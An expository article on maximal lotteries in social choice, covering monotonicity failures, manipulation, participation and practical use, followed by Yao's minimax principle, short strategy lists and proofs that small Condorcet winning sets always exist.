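Rivest and Shen's simulation of 10,000 elections on a sphere gives an idea of how much the lottery gains. About 64% of the elections had a Condorcet winner. For each of five other rules, the table shows how many more voters per hundred preferred the lottery's winner to that rule's winner than the reverse, on average, and how often that rule's winner was in the lottery's support:

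| Rule | Lottery's average lead (votes per 100) | Winner in the support |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 3.00 | 55.2% |
| STV | 1.39 | 73.0% |
| Borda | 0.25 | 89.1% |
| Minimax | 0.02 | 99.2% |
| Schulze | 0.01 | 99.5% |

The lottery cannot lose this comparison in expectation, so the more informative result is the size of the gap. Schulze's rule fell short by less than one vote in ten thousand on average, and it uses chance only to break ties. In elections like these, average voter satisfaction is therefore a weak reason to prefer the lottery, and the consistency properties are stronger ones.

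For people who object to chance, Rivest and Shen propose a variant called GTD, which computes the same probabilities and elects the candidate with the highest one. In the simulation it did slightly better than the lottery against all five rules, although nothing guarantees this in general. But GTD is not independent of clones. In the 900-voter election from the urn experiment, A has a probability of 1/3, B 1/6 and C 1/2, so GTD elects C. If three versions of C run instead, and the voters divide equally among the three orders of Condorcet's cycle when ranking them, each version gets 1/6 and GTD elects A. The clones' combined probability is still 1/2, but GTD compares candidates individually, which brings back vote splitting.

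### When extra support hurts

Most people expect a fair rule never to reduce a candidate's chances when a voter moves that candidate up on a ballot. Maximal lotteries violate this property, which is called monotonicity. The earlier five-voter election had two ballots ranking A, B, C, two ranking B, C, A and one ranking C, A, B. Adding two voters with the opposite rankings A, B, C and C, B, A doesn't change the lottery, because their ballots cancel out and the margins in the cycle are still 1, 3 and 1.

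Now the voter with C, B, A moves A above B. A beats B by 3 votes instead of 1, and the rule for cycles gives new probabilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| After | 3/7 | 1/7 | 3/7 |

A's chance falls from 60% to about 43% because one more voter prefers A to B. B is now riskier to name in the gamblers' game, because B loses to A by more. But B is also the only candidate who beats C, so naming B less often helps C, who beats A.

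A weaker property survives. When a voter moves x up past y and changes nothing else, the ratio of x's probability to y's cannot fall. Let M be the old margin matrix, in votes, and N the new one. They differ only in the contest between x and y, where x gains two votes. If p is maximal before the change and q after it, then p′Mq ≥ 0 and q′Np ≥ 0. Since p′Mq = −q′Mp, adding the two inequalities gives

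q′(N − M)p = 2(q_x p_y − q_y p_x) ≥ 0,

so q_x p_y is at least q_y p_x. In the example, A remains three times as likely as B, and everything that A and B lose goes to C. The 2021 journal version of *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* reports that every version of the rule violates ordinary monotonicity and satisfies a relative notion of it.

How serious this looks depends on which of the two properties one wants. In *Practical Preferential Voting Rules*, Brandt considers eleven voting paradoxes from a list by Felsenthal. STV suffers from seven, Schulze's rule from four and maximal lotteries from none, though he brackets the entry for extra support. Rivest and Shen are more cautious and concede that election authorities who find the failure confusing might reasonably choose a monotonic rule such as Schulze's.

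*Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) uses Condorcet's cycle to show that a new candidate can also help an existing one. If only A and B run, two of the three voters prefer A, so B has no chance of winning. When C enters, the cycle appears and B's probability rises to 1/3. This cannot happen under random dictatorship, where a newcomer can only take first places away from others. For maximal lotteries, independence of clones rules it out only when the newcomer is an exact clone.

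### Who can gain from a false ballot?

Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that few voting rules prevent strategic voting, even when they choose the winner by lottery. Researchers credit Hugo Sonnenschein with one consequence of this theorem, which concerns rules that never elect a candidate if every voter prefers the same other candidate. With three or more candidates, random dictatorships are the only such rules under which a false ballot can never raise a voter's expected utility, whatever utilities lie behind the voter's ranking.

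Maximal lotteries therefore have to fail, and *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) shows how in the five-voter election. One of the two voters who rank the candidates B, C, A pretends to rank them C, A, B. The probabilities change from 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and C to 3/5 for C and 1/5 each for A and B. This moves probability from the voter's last choice to their second choice and leaves their favourite's chance unchanged, so anyone who ranks the candidates B, C, A would welcome it, however strong or weak their preferences. The failure of monotonicity offers a similar opportunity, since the voter who ranked the candidates C, B, A more than doubled C's chance of winning by moving A up.

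When there is a Condorcet winner, however, no voter can manipulate any version of the rule, if voters prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better candidate. The journal version, like the conference paper, states this for all maximal lottery schemes. For the version with plain margins and strict rankings, the reason is short:

1. Let A be the Condorcet winner, so that A beats everyone by at least one vote. A voter who prefers some candidate to A already supports that candidate against A, and no false ballot can add to this support.
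2. The voter can only pretend to prefer to A some candidates who are really worse. This shifts each of those contests by two votes, so a worse candidate can beat A by one vote at most.
3. The lottery that results from the lie must have an expected margin over A of zero or more. The candidates whom the voter really prefers to A each lose to A by at least one vote, and the worse ones each win by at most one.
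4. The worse candidates must therefore have at least as much probability together as the better ones.

A voter who lies replaces a certain win for A with a lottery that is at least as likely to elect someone they like less than A as someone they like more. The lottery may still tempt a voter whose preferences differ in strength. Suppose three voters rank the candidates C, A, B; B, A, C; and A, C, B. A is the Condorcet winner. If the first voter reports C, B, A instead, a cycle appears and each candidate gets 1/3. The voter is now as likely to get C, whom they prefer to A, as B, whom they like less, so by the theorem's comparison they gain nothing. But a voter who strongly prefers C and hardly cares whether A or B wins would take the gamble.

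The protection disappears when there is no Condorcet winner. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker proved that some voter can always gain by lying if no candidate beats or ties every other and each possible ranking appears on at least one ballot. They also simulated elections with three to six candidates and up to about 30 voters, running 2,000 for each combination they tested and trying every false ballot. As the number of voters grew, the share of elections that a voter could manipulate quickly approached the share without a Condorcet winner, which is about a quarter for five candidates. These figures probably overstate the danger in practice, because a voter needs to know the other ballots well to manipulate the result.

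Other rules that always elect the Condorcet winner have the same problem. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong proved that with four or more candidates and an odd number of voters (at least five), every such rule lets some voter gain by lying. With three candidates, a rule Richard Potthoff proposed in 1970 avoids this problem. It elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives each candidate a 1/3 chance. When no two candidates tie, this is the same lottery as that of the tournament game.

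Relaxing the requirement that a Condorcet winner be elected with certainty does not help much either. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, looked for rules under which no voter can gain by lying, and which favour Condorcet winners as far as possible while avoiding candidates whom everyone likes less than some other candidate. The only such rules that treat all voters and all candidates alike are mixtures of random dictatorship and a randomised Copeland rule, which draws candidates in proportion to their pairwise wins. With ten candidates and no ties, a Condorcet winner has nine of the 45 wins, so the Copeland part elects that candidate one time in five.

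### Is the tournament game a better choice?

A single ballot rarely reverses a majority in a large electorate, so the tournament game is much harder to manipulate. In the simulations with five candidates, the share of elections that one voter could manipulate fell as the electorate grew. But the tournament game also responds less to what voters want. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker give an example with 100 voters:

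| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 49 | C, A, B |
| 48 | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, A |

Majority preferences form a cycle, so the tournament game gives B a probability of 1/3, although 97 voters prefer A to B. Using margins instead gives B 4% and C 94%. Still, oddly, A gets only 2%, half as much as B, because A's probability depends on B's margin over C, which is just two votes.

The tournament game can also produce an inefficient lottery. A lottery is inefficient if, under any utilities consistent with the rankings, some other lottery gives every voter at least as high an expected utility and gives some voter a higher one. In an election with five voters and nine candidates, the tournament game gives each candidate probability 1/9. Every voter ranks each of D, E and F directly above a different one of G, H and I, so moving the probability of G, H and I to D, E and F would benefit all five voters.

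Brandl, Brandt and Stricker proved that such inefficiency can occur under every version of the rule except the one that uses plain margins. That version also passes a stricter test, which requires that no other lottery be at least as likely as not to give each voter a better candidate, and more likely than not to do so for some voter. The difference may be small in practice, since they found no inefficient lotteries of the tournament game in their simulations.

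### Does it pay to vote?

Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more candidates, every rule without lotteries that elects Condorcet winners sometimes gives a voter a reason not to vote, a problem called the no-show paradox. In *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2019), Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer gave a short proof that maximal lotteries avoid this paradox in one sense.

Let a group of voters decide whether to take part. Write G for the matrix of margins within the group, in votes, N for the margins among everyone else, and M = N + G for the whole electorate. Let p be the lottery if the group votes and q the lottery if it abstains. Then

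p′Gq = p′Mq − p′Nq = p′Mq + q′Np ≥ 0,

because p is maximal for M and q is maximal for N. A randomly chosen member of the group is therefore at least as likely to prefer the candidate drawn from p as the one drawn from q. For a group of one, this means that voting is at least as likely to improve the result as to make it worse. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer also proved a converse. If a rule has this property, always elects Condorcet winners, and gives the same result when every voter is duplicated, it must choose maximal lotteries.

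A voter can still regret having voted. Suppose two voters rank the candidates B, C, A, two rank them C, A, B and one ranks them A, B, C. The lottery gives B a probability of 3/5 and A and C 1/5 each. If a sixth voter joins with the ranking A, B, C, the ballots form two copies of Condorcet's cycle, so each candidate gets 1/3. B loses 4/15, which is split equally between A, the new voter's favourite, and C, their last choice. If the new voter likes B almost as much as A, this result is worse for them than not voting.

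The theorem permits this because it covers only how often one lottery produces a better candidate than the other, not how much better that candidate is. No rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, whether or not it uses lotteries, can give a guarantee that covers every possible utility.

Some voters' ballots may also change nothing. If a Condorcet winner leads every head-to-head contest by ten votes, one more ballot doesn't affect the result. Under random dictatorship, each additional ballot raises the chance of its first choice, unless that candidate was already certain to win. But Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong proved that with four or more candidates, no rule that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally can always reward participation in this way and also pass the stricter efficiency test.

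### What does a minority get?

When 51 of 100 colleagues prefer one of two restaurants, a maximal lottery chooses that restaurant every day, while random dictatorship would choose the other on about 49 days in a hundred. Similarly, when the lottery divides a budget, 49% of the voters may get no money for their proposal. The same people can lose every time, which is perhaps the most serious objection to using the rule for repeated decisions. This objection applies equally when developers train a language model towards a maximal lottery.

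The defence for giving up proportional shares is that they are incompatible with composition consistency, as the proof of the main theorem showed. A supporter of proportional shares can accept losing composition consistency, since random dictatorship is still independent of clones.

Giving minorities a share of the probability also has drawbacks. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong describe five voters, of whom three rank the candidates A, B, C, one B, A, C and one C, A, B. Random dictatorship gives A a probability of 3/5 and the others 1/5 each. The first three voters would prefer electing A for certain. The other two would lose a one-in-five chance of their favourite but avoid an equal chance of their last choice, so they are indifferent if they compare lotteries by which more often gives the better candidate. Random dictatorship also gives a candidate whom only one voter ranks first some chance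 of winning, even if everyone else ranks that candidate last.

Neither rule takes account of how strongly people feel. Suppose 51 voters rank the candidates A > B > C and 49 rank them C > B > A. B may be a compromise that everyone would gladly accept, but B can't win under either rule, because a maximal lottery elects A and random dictatorship elects A or C.

### Use in practice

Maximal lotteries have a small following, mostly online. Rémi Peyre and Lê Nguyên Hoang popularised the tournament game in France as *scrutin de Condorcet randomisé*, or randomised Condorcet voting, and two of Hoang's videos about it drew a large audience. Anyone can run a vote with the tournament game on a French website, or with margins on Pnyx, a tool from the Technical University of Munich. Another site, voting.ml, computes maximal lotteries from users' ballots. These tools show that the calculation is easy,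 but they are little evidence of how the public would react to filling an important office by lottery.

Rivest and Shen nevertheless recommend the rule for real ranked-ballot elections. Each polling station only has to report its pairwise counts, which officials can add up. With ten candidates there are 45 pairwise contests to report, far less information than an STV count needs. Rivest and Shen see three practical drawbacks: the game theory may confuse voters and officials, a cycle requires dice or a similar device, and it is unclear how to audit such an election efficiently. Many other ranked-ballot rules have the same auditing problem.

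## How is Yao's principle related to maximal lotteries?

Yao's principle, which Andrew Yao published in 1977, applies the minimax theorem to randomized algorithms, which make random choices as they run. It treats the choice of an algorithm as a zero-sum game against an opponent who chooses the input. Computer scientists use it to prove that some problems require a lot of computation even for randomized algorithms. A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy of another zero-sum game, but the voting rule uses the equilibrium probabilities, while Yao's principle is about the value of the game.

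### From the minimax theorem to Yao's principle

A deterministic algorithm always takes the same steps on the same input. A randomised algorithm also tosses coins, so the number of steps it takes on one input can vary from run to run. Fixing the results of all the coin tosses leaves a deterministic algorithm, so a randomised algorithm is a probability distribution over deterministic algorithms, just as a lottery is a probability distribution over candidates.

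Take a finite set of deterministic algorithms for a problem and a finite set of inputs. Let c(a, x) be the cost of algorithm a on input x, such as the number of steps. Write p for a distribution over the algorithms and q for a distribution over the inputs. Yao's principle states that

min over p of (max over x of Σ_a p_a c(a, x)) = max over q of (min over a of Σ_x q_x c(a, x)).

The left side is the expected cost of the best randomised algorithm on its worst input. The right side is the average cost of the best deterministic algorithm on inputs drawn from the hardest distribution.

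To derive this, suppose one player chooses an algorithm, the other chooses an input, and the first pays the cost to the second. By the minimax theorem, it doesn't matter who commits first if both may use mixed strategies. But the player who moves second does not need a mixed strategy. Against a fixed p, the expected cost of a mix of inputs is a weighted average of the expected costs of single inputs, so some single input is at least as costly as the mix. Similarly, some single algorithm does at least as well against a fixed q as any randomised one. Replacing the second mover's mix with the best single choice on both sides of the minimax theorem gives Yao's principle. Because the second mover doesn't need a mix, we can also check whether a lottery is maximal by testing it only against single candidates.

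The player who commits first usually does need to randomise. Cosson and Massoulié (2026), in *The value of random zero-sum games*, place the value v of the game between two numbers that involve no randomness:

max over x of (min over a of c(a, x)) ≤ v ≤ min over a of (max over x of c(a, x)).

The right side is the worst-case cost of the best deterministic algorithm. The left side is the cost when the opponent announces a single input and the other player answers with the algorithm that has the lowest cost on it.

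### A prize in one of three boxes

Someone has hidden a prize in one of three boxes, and the cost is the number of boxes we open, including the one with the prize. A deterministic algorithm is an order in which to open them, so there are six:

| Order | Prize in box 1 | Prize in box 2 | Prize in box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
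| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Every column averages 2, so an algorithm that picks one of the six orders at random opens two boxes on average, wherever the prize is. This shows that the value is at most 2. Every row also averages 2, so if each box is equally likely to hold the prize, every order opens two boxes on average, and the value is at least 2. Without randomness, the two numbers in the inequality above would be 1 and 3.

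The best randomised algorithm is not unique. Tossing a coin to choose between the order 1, 2, 3 and its reverse also takes 2 steps on average to reach each box. This works for any number of boxes. With 1,000 boxes, one order reaches box i after i steps and the other after 1,001 − i, so the average is 500.5 for every box.

### The half that needs no minimax theorem

Most uses of Yao's principle rely only on an inequality. For any randomised algorithm p and any distribution q over inputs,

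max over x of Σ_a p_a c(a, x) ≥ Σ_x q_x Σ_a p_a c(a, x) = Σ_a p_a Σ_x q_x c(a, x) ≥ min over a of Σ_x q_x c(a, x).

The first step holds because the largest of several numbers is at least their average, and the last holds because an average is at least the smallest number in it. The middle step only changes the order of addition. *Randomization can be as helpful as a glimpse of the future* (2015) points out that this direction does not depend on the minimax theorem or any other result from game theory.

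To show that every randomised algorithm is slow on some input, it is therefore enough to find one distribution of inputs on which every deterministic algorithm is slow on average. This helps because deterministic algorithms are usually much easier to analyse. Any distribution gives a valid bound, though perhaps a weak one. If the prize is in box 1 with probability 1/2 and in each of the others with probability 1/4, opening the boxes in the order 1, 2, 3 takes only 1.75 openings on average, so this distribution proves a bound of 1.75, while the exact bound is 2. By the equality, some distribution always gives the exact bound, so someone who can't prove a good bound may have chosen the wrong distribution.

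Yao first applied the principle to networks. According to Cosson and Massoulié, he showed that any randomised algorithm for testing whether a network's points can all be paired along its links must check, on average, a number of possible links that grows with the square of the number of points.

Sorting is a simpler example. A comparison sort learns about the items only by asking which of two is larger, and its cost is the number of such questions. *Comparison-based Lower Bounds for Sorting*, a set of lecture notes, proves a lower bound for n different items:

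1. Make all n! possible orders of the items equally likely.
2. Draw a deterministic algorithm as a tree in which each comparison is a fork with two branches. Every order of the items requires a different rearrangement, so the tree ends in n! leaves. The depth of a leaf is the number of comparisons that the algorithm makes on that order.
3. The average depth is smallest when all leaves are on one level or on two neighbouring levels. In any other tree, we can take two sibling leaves from the deepest level D and attach them below the shallowest leaf, at level d. The tree loses two leaves at level D and one at level d, and gains two at level d + 1 and one at level D − 1. The total depth falls by D − d − 1, which is at least 1.
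4. In the best tree, every leaf therefore has a depth of at least log₂(n!), rounded down. Every deterministic algorithm needs at least this many comparisons on average.
5. By the inequality, every randomised algorithm needs at least as many on its worst input.

The bound grows in proportion to n log n. For ten items it is 21 comparisons. For three items, the best tree has two leaves at depth 2 and four at depth 3, so the average depth is 8/3. A randomised algorithm can achieve an expected 8/3 comparisons on every input by shuffling the items before following the tree, so the value of the game is 8/3. Without randomness, the worst case takes three comparisons.

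### The two games side by side

| | Yao's game | Voting game |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses | an algorithm | a candidate |
| Second player chooses | an input | a candidate |
| Payoff | cost of the algorithm on the input, which the first player pays | majority margin of the first candidate over the second |
| First player's mixed strategy | randomised algorithm | lottery |
| Second player's mixed strategy | distribution over inputs | lottery |
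| Value | cost of solving the problem, unknown in advance | 0 |
| Equilibrium strategies | a best randomised algorithm and a hardest distribution | maximal lotteries |
| What researchers want to know | the value | the strategy |

The voting game is symmetric, so its value is 0 whatever the voters prefer. Some researchers define the payoffs differently. For example, *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) uses the share of voters who prefer one candidate to the other, which makes the value 1/2 in every election. Under either definition, the information about voters' preferences is in the probabilities in the optimal strategies, not in the value. Brandl and Brandt (2019), in *Justifying optimal play via consistency*, similarly note that the value of every symmetric zero-sum game is zero, but finding the optimal strategies takes work.

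Yao's game is not symmetric, because one player chooses an algorithm and the other chooses an input. In the voting game, the same lottery can be optimal for both players. It guarantees the first player an expected margin of at least 0, and the second player's use of it proves that no lottery can guarantee more. The strategies also have different uses. The value of Yao's game measures how hard the problem is, and the strategies are mainly a means of proving that value. Nobody has to draw an input from the hard distribution, whereas a group that uses a maximal lottery draws the winner from it.

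The games also differ in size. A computer can instantly solve the linear program for ten candidates. But sorting ten items involves 3,628,800 inputs and far more algorithms, so researchers have to guess a hard distribution, usually from the problem's symmetry.

It is less clear how much randomness matters for algorithms. Cosson and Massoulié observe that in a game with random payoffs, mixed strategies typically do far better than pure ones. But most computer scientists believe that if a randomised algorithm can solve a yes-or-no problem in polynomial time, some deterministic algorithm can too. If they are right, the cost matrices of these problems must be very unlike random ones. For instance, there might be many more algorithms than inputs, or any mix of two algorithms might perform about as well as some third algorithm. Elections with a majority cycle have no such substitute for the lottery,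 because a single candidate could replace it only by beating or tying with everyone else.

### Duplicate algorithms and clones

Suppose we add a copy of algorithm a, with the same cost as a on every input. A randomised algorithm can now divide a's probability between the two, but its expected cost on each input depends only on their total probability, so the value of the game stays the same. Copying an input doesn't change the value either, because it only repeats a number in the list of expected costs from which the opponent picks the largest.

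This matters because one can write the same algorithm in countless ways, and the difficulty of a problem should not depend on how many of these versions are on the list. A method that gives every program on the list the same probability does not meet this requirement. In the example with three boxes, the method is optimal as long as each order is on the list once. If the order 1, 2, 3 appears five times, the list has ten programs, and the average number of boxes opened when the prize is in box 3 rises from 2 to 2.4, although the value of the game is still 2.

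Clones in an election are nearly duplicates. If two clones tie with each other, they have identical rows and identical columns in the margin matrix, so they are exact duplicates. Clones that don't tie differ only in their contests with each other. When a clone set replaces a candidate b, a block of margins among the clones replaces the single entry m(b, b) = 0. This block is itself a symmetric game with a value of 0, so, as in the earlier proof, a player loses nothing by dividing b's probability according to a maximal lottery among the clones. Duplication in Yao's game also replaces a single entry with a block of the same value, but all the entries in that block are equal, so any division of the probability works.

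An unchanged value is not enough for a voting rule, however, because the value is 0 with or without clones. The other candidates are protected only if their probabilities also stay the same. Game theorists have likewise distinguished a game's value from the strategies used to play it. As Brandl and Brandt recount, Hart and colleagues showed in 1994 that a few axioms, including one that says duplicate rows and columns are irrelevant, imply that people judge a zero-sum game by its value. But they conceded that this did not prove that rational players must use equilibrium strategies. Brandl and Brandt's own axiom, an earlier version of the consequentialism they later used for Nash equilibrium, is about the strategies. Combined with similar axioms, it permits only strategies that guarantee the value.

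### How many pure strategies are enough?

An optimal randomised algorithm may have to mix too many deterministic ones to list. In 1994, Lipton and Young's *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* showed that a short list is enough if one accepts a small loss. Ingo Althöfer proved the same result independently. Suppose all costs lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent has m pure strategies. Then for every ε > 0 there is a list of about ln(m)/(2ε²) algorithms, possibly with repetitions, such that picking one at random costs less than v + ε on average, whatever the input.

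The proof draws the list at random:

1. Draw k algorithms independently from the optimal mixed strategy.
2. Fix an input. The list's average cost on it is the average of k independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with an expected value of at most v. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such averages stray, the probability that it reaches v + ε is at most e^(−2kε²).
3. There are m inputs, so the expected number of inputs on which the list costs v + ε or more is at most m·e^(−2kε²). This is less than 1 if k is greater than ln(m)/(2ε²).
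4. The number of such inputs is a whole number. If its average over all possible lists is less than 1, it must be 0 for at least one list.

With ε = 0.1, a list of 691 algorithms is enough for a million inputs, and a list of 1,382 is enough for a trillion. By the same argument, the opponent needs only a short list of inputs.

Lipton and Young used this to show that hard problems have short lists of hard inputs. Consider a yes-or-no question about strings of n bits, and circuits (fixed networks of logic gates) that are too small to answer it correctly for every string. One player chooses a circuit of size s, the other chooses a string, and the payoff is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the value were well below 1/2, there would be a short list of circuits whose majority is right on every string. A single circuit could compute this majority while being smaller than the smallest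 circuit that answers the question, which is impossible. The value is therefore close to 1/2, and the player choosing strings has a short list that is nearly as hard as any distribution. If n is large enough and s is at most 1/(27n) of the size the question requires, there is a list of 9s strings such that every circuit of size s is wrong on at least a sixth of them.

In general, the factor log(m) is unavoidable. An example is the tournament game on a random tournament, where a coin toss has decided which of each pair of the m options beats the other. The probability that a particular option beats all k members of a list is 1/2^k. If m is much larger than 2^k, some option almost certainly does, and an opponent who chooses it wins every time. The length of a good list must therefore grow at least logarithmically with m. But when the margins count, *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections*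 (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) proves that the length needs to depend only on ε, not on the number of candidates.

### Limits of the principle

The equality does not limit the length of a randomised algorithm's description. Lipton and Young note that this length may have to grow exponentially with the size of the input, and that researchers had therefore mainly used the inequality. Short lists remove much of this problem, because if a small error is allowed, the description only has to grow in proportion to the input size.

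The algorithms so far have always given the right answer and differed only in how much computation they use. Monte Carlo algorithms keep to a fixed limit on computation but may be wrong, so the payoff is the probability of an error. *On Quantum Versions of the Yao Principle* states that, for a given limit, the best success rate of a randomised algorithm on its worst input equals the best success rate of a deterministic algorithm on the hardest distribution. A lower-bound proof must therefore cover deterministic algorithms that are wrong on some inputs, as well as those that are always correct.

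Each budget defines a separate game, and the hardest distribution for that game may be easy at another level of error. Suppose that a distribution consists mostly of very hard yes-or-no questions but includes a trivial one with probability γ. An algorithm that answers the trivial questions and guesses the rest is right with probability (1 + γ)/2 on a tiny budget. *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* (Ben-David and Blais, 2020) proves that in many models of computation a single distribution is hard at every level. Let R be the budget needed to keep the error below 1/3 on every input. On their distribution, any algorithm that is right with probability (1 + γ)/2 needs a budget of at least a constant times γ²R. The factor γ² reflects the roughly 1/γ² runs needed to turn such a slight advantage into a reliable answer by majority vote.

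With infinitely many strategies, the equality can fail. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and the larger number wins. Whatever distribution one player announces, the other can name a number so large that it wins almost every time, so committing first is always a disadvantage. This game can also be seen as an election with infinitely many candidates and one voter who always prefers the larger number, and it has no maximal lottery. *Extension of Minimax for Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (2023) warns that in such general settings the best bound from a distribution over inputs may be lower than the true complexity.

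The inequality usually still holds if the probabilities are well defined and one can still change the order of averaging. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) checks both conditions before applying the inequality to algorithms that search for the minimum of a convex function, where the input can be any of infinitely many functions.

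Yao's principle also assumes that the opponent fixes the input before the algorithm makes its random choices. If the opponent could watch us open the boxes and keep moving the prize to a closed one, we would have to open all three every time.

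## What does this equilibrium prove about committees and winners?

Researchers use an equilibrium lottery to prove that every election contains a small committee with the property they want. They draw a few candidates from the lottery and show that at least one possible draw must have that property. The committee is a fixed list, so the result holds even for groups that would never elect anyone at random. Similarly, a short list of algorithms drawn from an optimal mix can do nearly as well as the mix itself.

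### Stable lotteries

In a variant of the gamblers' bet, the defender names k candidates while the attacker still names only one. A random voter picks a favourite from the named candidates, and the gambler who named that candidate wins. Yu Cheng, Zhihao Jiang, Kamesh Munagala and Kangning Wang introduced this game in 2020 to study how a group should choose k winners instead of one.

A voter prefers candidate a to a committee if the voter ranks a above every member. A stable lottery is a probability distribution over committees of k candidates with the following guarantee: for every candidate a, the share of voters who prefer a to the committee is on average at most 1/(k + 1). The survey in SIGecom Exchanges proves that one always exists:

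1. By the minimax theorem, the defender can do as well by committing first as by replying to the attacker's announced distribution.
2. Suppose the attacker announces a distribution. The defender copies it, drawing k candidates independently from the same distribution.
3. All k + 1 names now come from one distribution, so the attacker's name is the random voter's favourite with probability at most 1/(k + 1).
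4. The defender must therefore also have a distribution over committees that, announced in advance, holds every attacker to 1/(k + 1).

For k = 1, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery by definition. For larger k, there is always a stable lottery over committees whose k members are drawn independently from one distribution over candidates. Drawing once from that distribution elects a single winner. As k grows, this voting rule approaches random dictatorship, because a candidate can beat a large sample only on ballots that rank it near the top.

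If there are two candidates, 60% of voters prefer A to B, and we settle ties between copies of the same name at random, A wins with probability 1 for k = 1, 0.8 for k = 2 and about 0.68 for k = 3, and the probability falls towards 0.6 as k grows. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* gives a property that makes this easy to check. If we draw k + 1 candidates and let a random voter choose among them, each candidate wins as often as in a single draw. With k = 2 and a probability of 0.8 for A, a supporter of A chooses A if any of the three draws is A, which has probability 0.992, and a supporter of B chooses A only if all three are A, which has probability 0.512. A therefore wins with probability 0.6 × 0.992 + 0.4 × 0.512 = 0.8.

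In a two-candidate election, a minority's candidate has some chance of winning once the minority's share exceeds 1/(k + 1). Stable lotteries are thus a compromise between majority rule and proportional shares. For k of 2 or more, they violate composition consistency, which allows only probabilities of 0 and 1 when a majority prefers one of two candidates.

### Committees that no majority would replace

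A Condorcet winning set is a committee such that, for every outside candidate, fewer than half the voters prefer that candidate to every member of the committee. Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine introduced the idea in 2011. A Condorcet winner is a winning set with one member. In Condorcet's cycle, any two candidates form a winning set, because only one voter in three ranks the remaining candidate first.

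Two candidates are not always enough. Suppose three parties, X, Y and Z, have five candidates each, and 15 voters all rank the members of each party consecutively. Five voters rank the parties XYZ, five YZX and five ZXY. Within each group of five, one voter ranks the members of every party 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the next 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and so on.

- If both committee members come from X, ten voters prefer any candidate from Z to both of them.
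- If one comes from X and the other from Y, consider the X candidate whose number comes just before that of the X member (5 comes before 1). Ten voters rank X above Y, and eight of those ten also prefer this candidate to the X member.

The other cases are the same by symmetry, so for any committee of two, at least 8 of the 15 voters prefer the same outsider to both members. With larger parties, this share approaches two thirds. A committee with one member from each party is safe, since at most four voters prefer any given outsider to all three members. The parties are clone sets, and the example is a Condorcet cycle with further cycles inside it.

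Elkind, Lang and Saffidine proved that every election with m candidates has a winning set of at most about log₂ m + 1 members. They conjectured that no fixed size would be enough for all elections, but a proof using stable lotteries showed that one is.

### Why fifteen candidates are always enough

The proof in SIGecom Exchanges, which adapts one by Jiang, Munagala and Wang, draws a committee from a stable lottery and compares both the committee and its challengers with the lottery itself. Checking the committee directly against each outside candidate would require a larger committee as the number of candidates grows, because each additional candidate is another chance for the committee to fail.

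Let *D* be a stable lottery over committees of 15. A voter compares two committees by the best candidate who belongs to only one of them. The voter's rank of a committee *S* is the probability that *S* is at least as good as a committee drawn from *D*. The voter's rank of a candidate *a* is the probability that the voter prefers *a* to a committee drawn from *D*. A voter who prefers *a* to *S* also prefers *a* to every committee no better than *S*, so the voter's rank of *a* is at least as high as their rank of *S*.

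1. The average rank of any candidate over all voters is at most 1/16. This is the guarantee of a stable lottery, with the averages taken in a different order.
2. For each voter, a committee drawn from D has a rank above 1/4 with probability at least 3/4. To see this, line up the committees from worst to best as blocks whose widths are their probabilities. The committees with a rank of 1/4 or less all fit into the first quarter of the line.
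3. On average, then, at least 3/4 of the voters give the drawn committee a rank above 1/4. Some committee S must do at least as well as this average.
4. Suppose that half the voters or more prefer some candidate a to S. At least a quarter of all voters then both prefer a to S and give S a rank above 1/4. These voters also give a a rank above 1/4.
5. The average rank of a is therefore more than 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, which contradicts step 1.

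So S is a Condorcet winning set. If the threshold were t instead of 1/4, the last step would give t(1/2 − t), which is largest at t = 1/4, so a better bound needs a different distribution or a finer argument.

### From fifteen to five

In *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024), Charikar, Lassota and colleagues lowered the number to six by changing the game's payoffs to suit the rest of the proof. Haoyu Song, Thành Nguyen and Young-San Lin lowered it to five in 2026, using a distribution based on the equilibrium of a market instead of a game.

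Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, give a version without the market. Here D is a distribution over single candidates, and a voter's rank of candidate a is the probability that the voter prefers a to one draw from D. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, there is a D such that, for every candidate, at most a share 1 − t of the voters give that candidate a rank above t.

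Now draw k candidates from D. Say that the committee covers a voter if every candidate whom the voter prefers to the whole committee has a rank above t. A single draw covers a given voter with probability at least 1 − t, so all k draws fail with probability at most tᵏ. Some committee therefore leaves at most a share tᵏ of the voters uncovered. Anyone who prefers a to this committee is either uncovered or gives a a rank above t, so the share of such voters is at most

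1 − t + tᵏ.

For k = 5 and t ≈ 0.67, this is about 46.5%. For k = 4, the best t gives 52.8%, so the argument narrowly fails.

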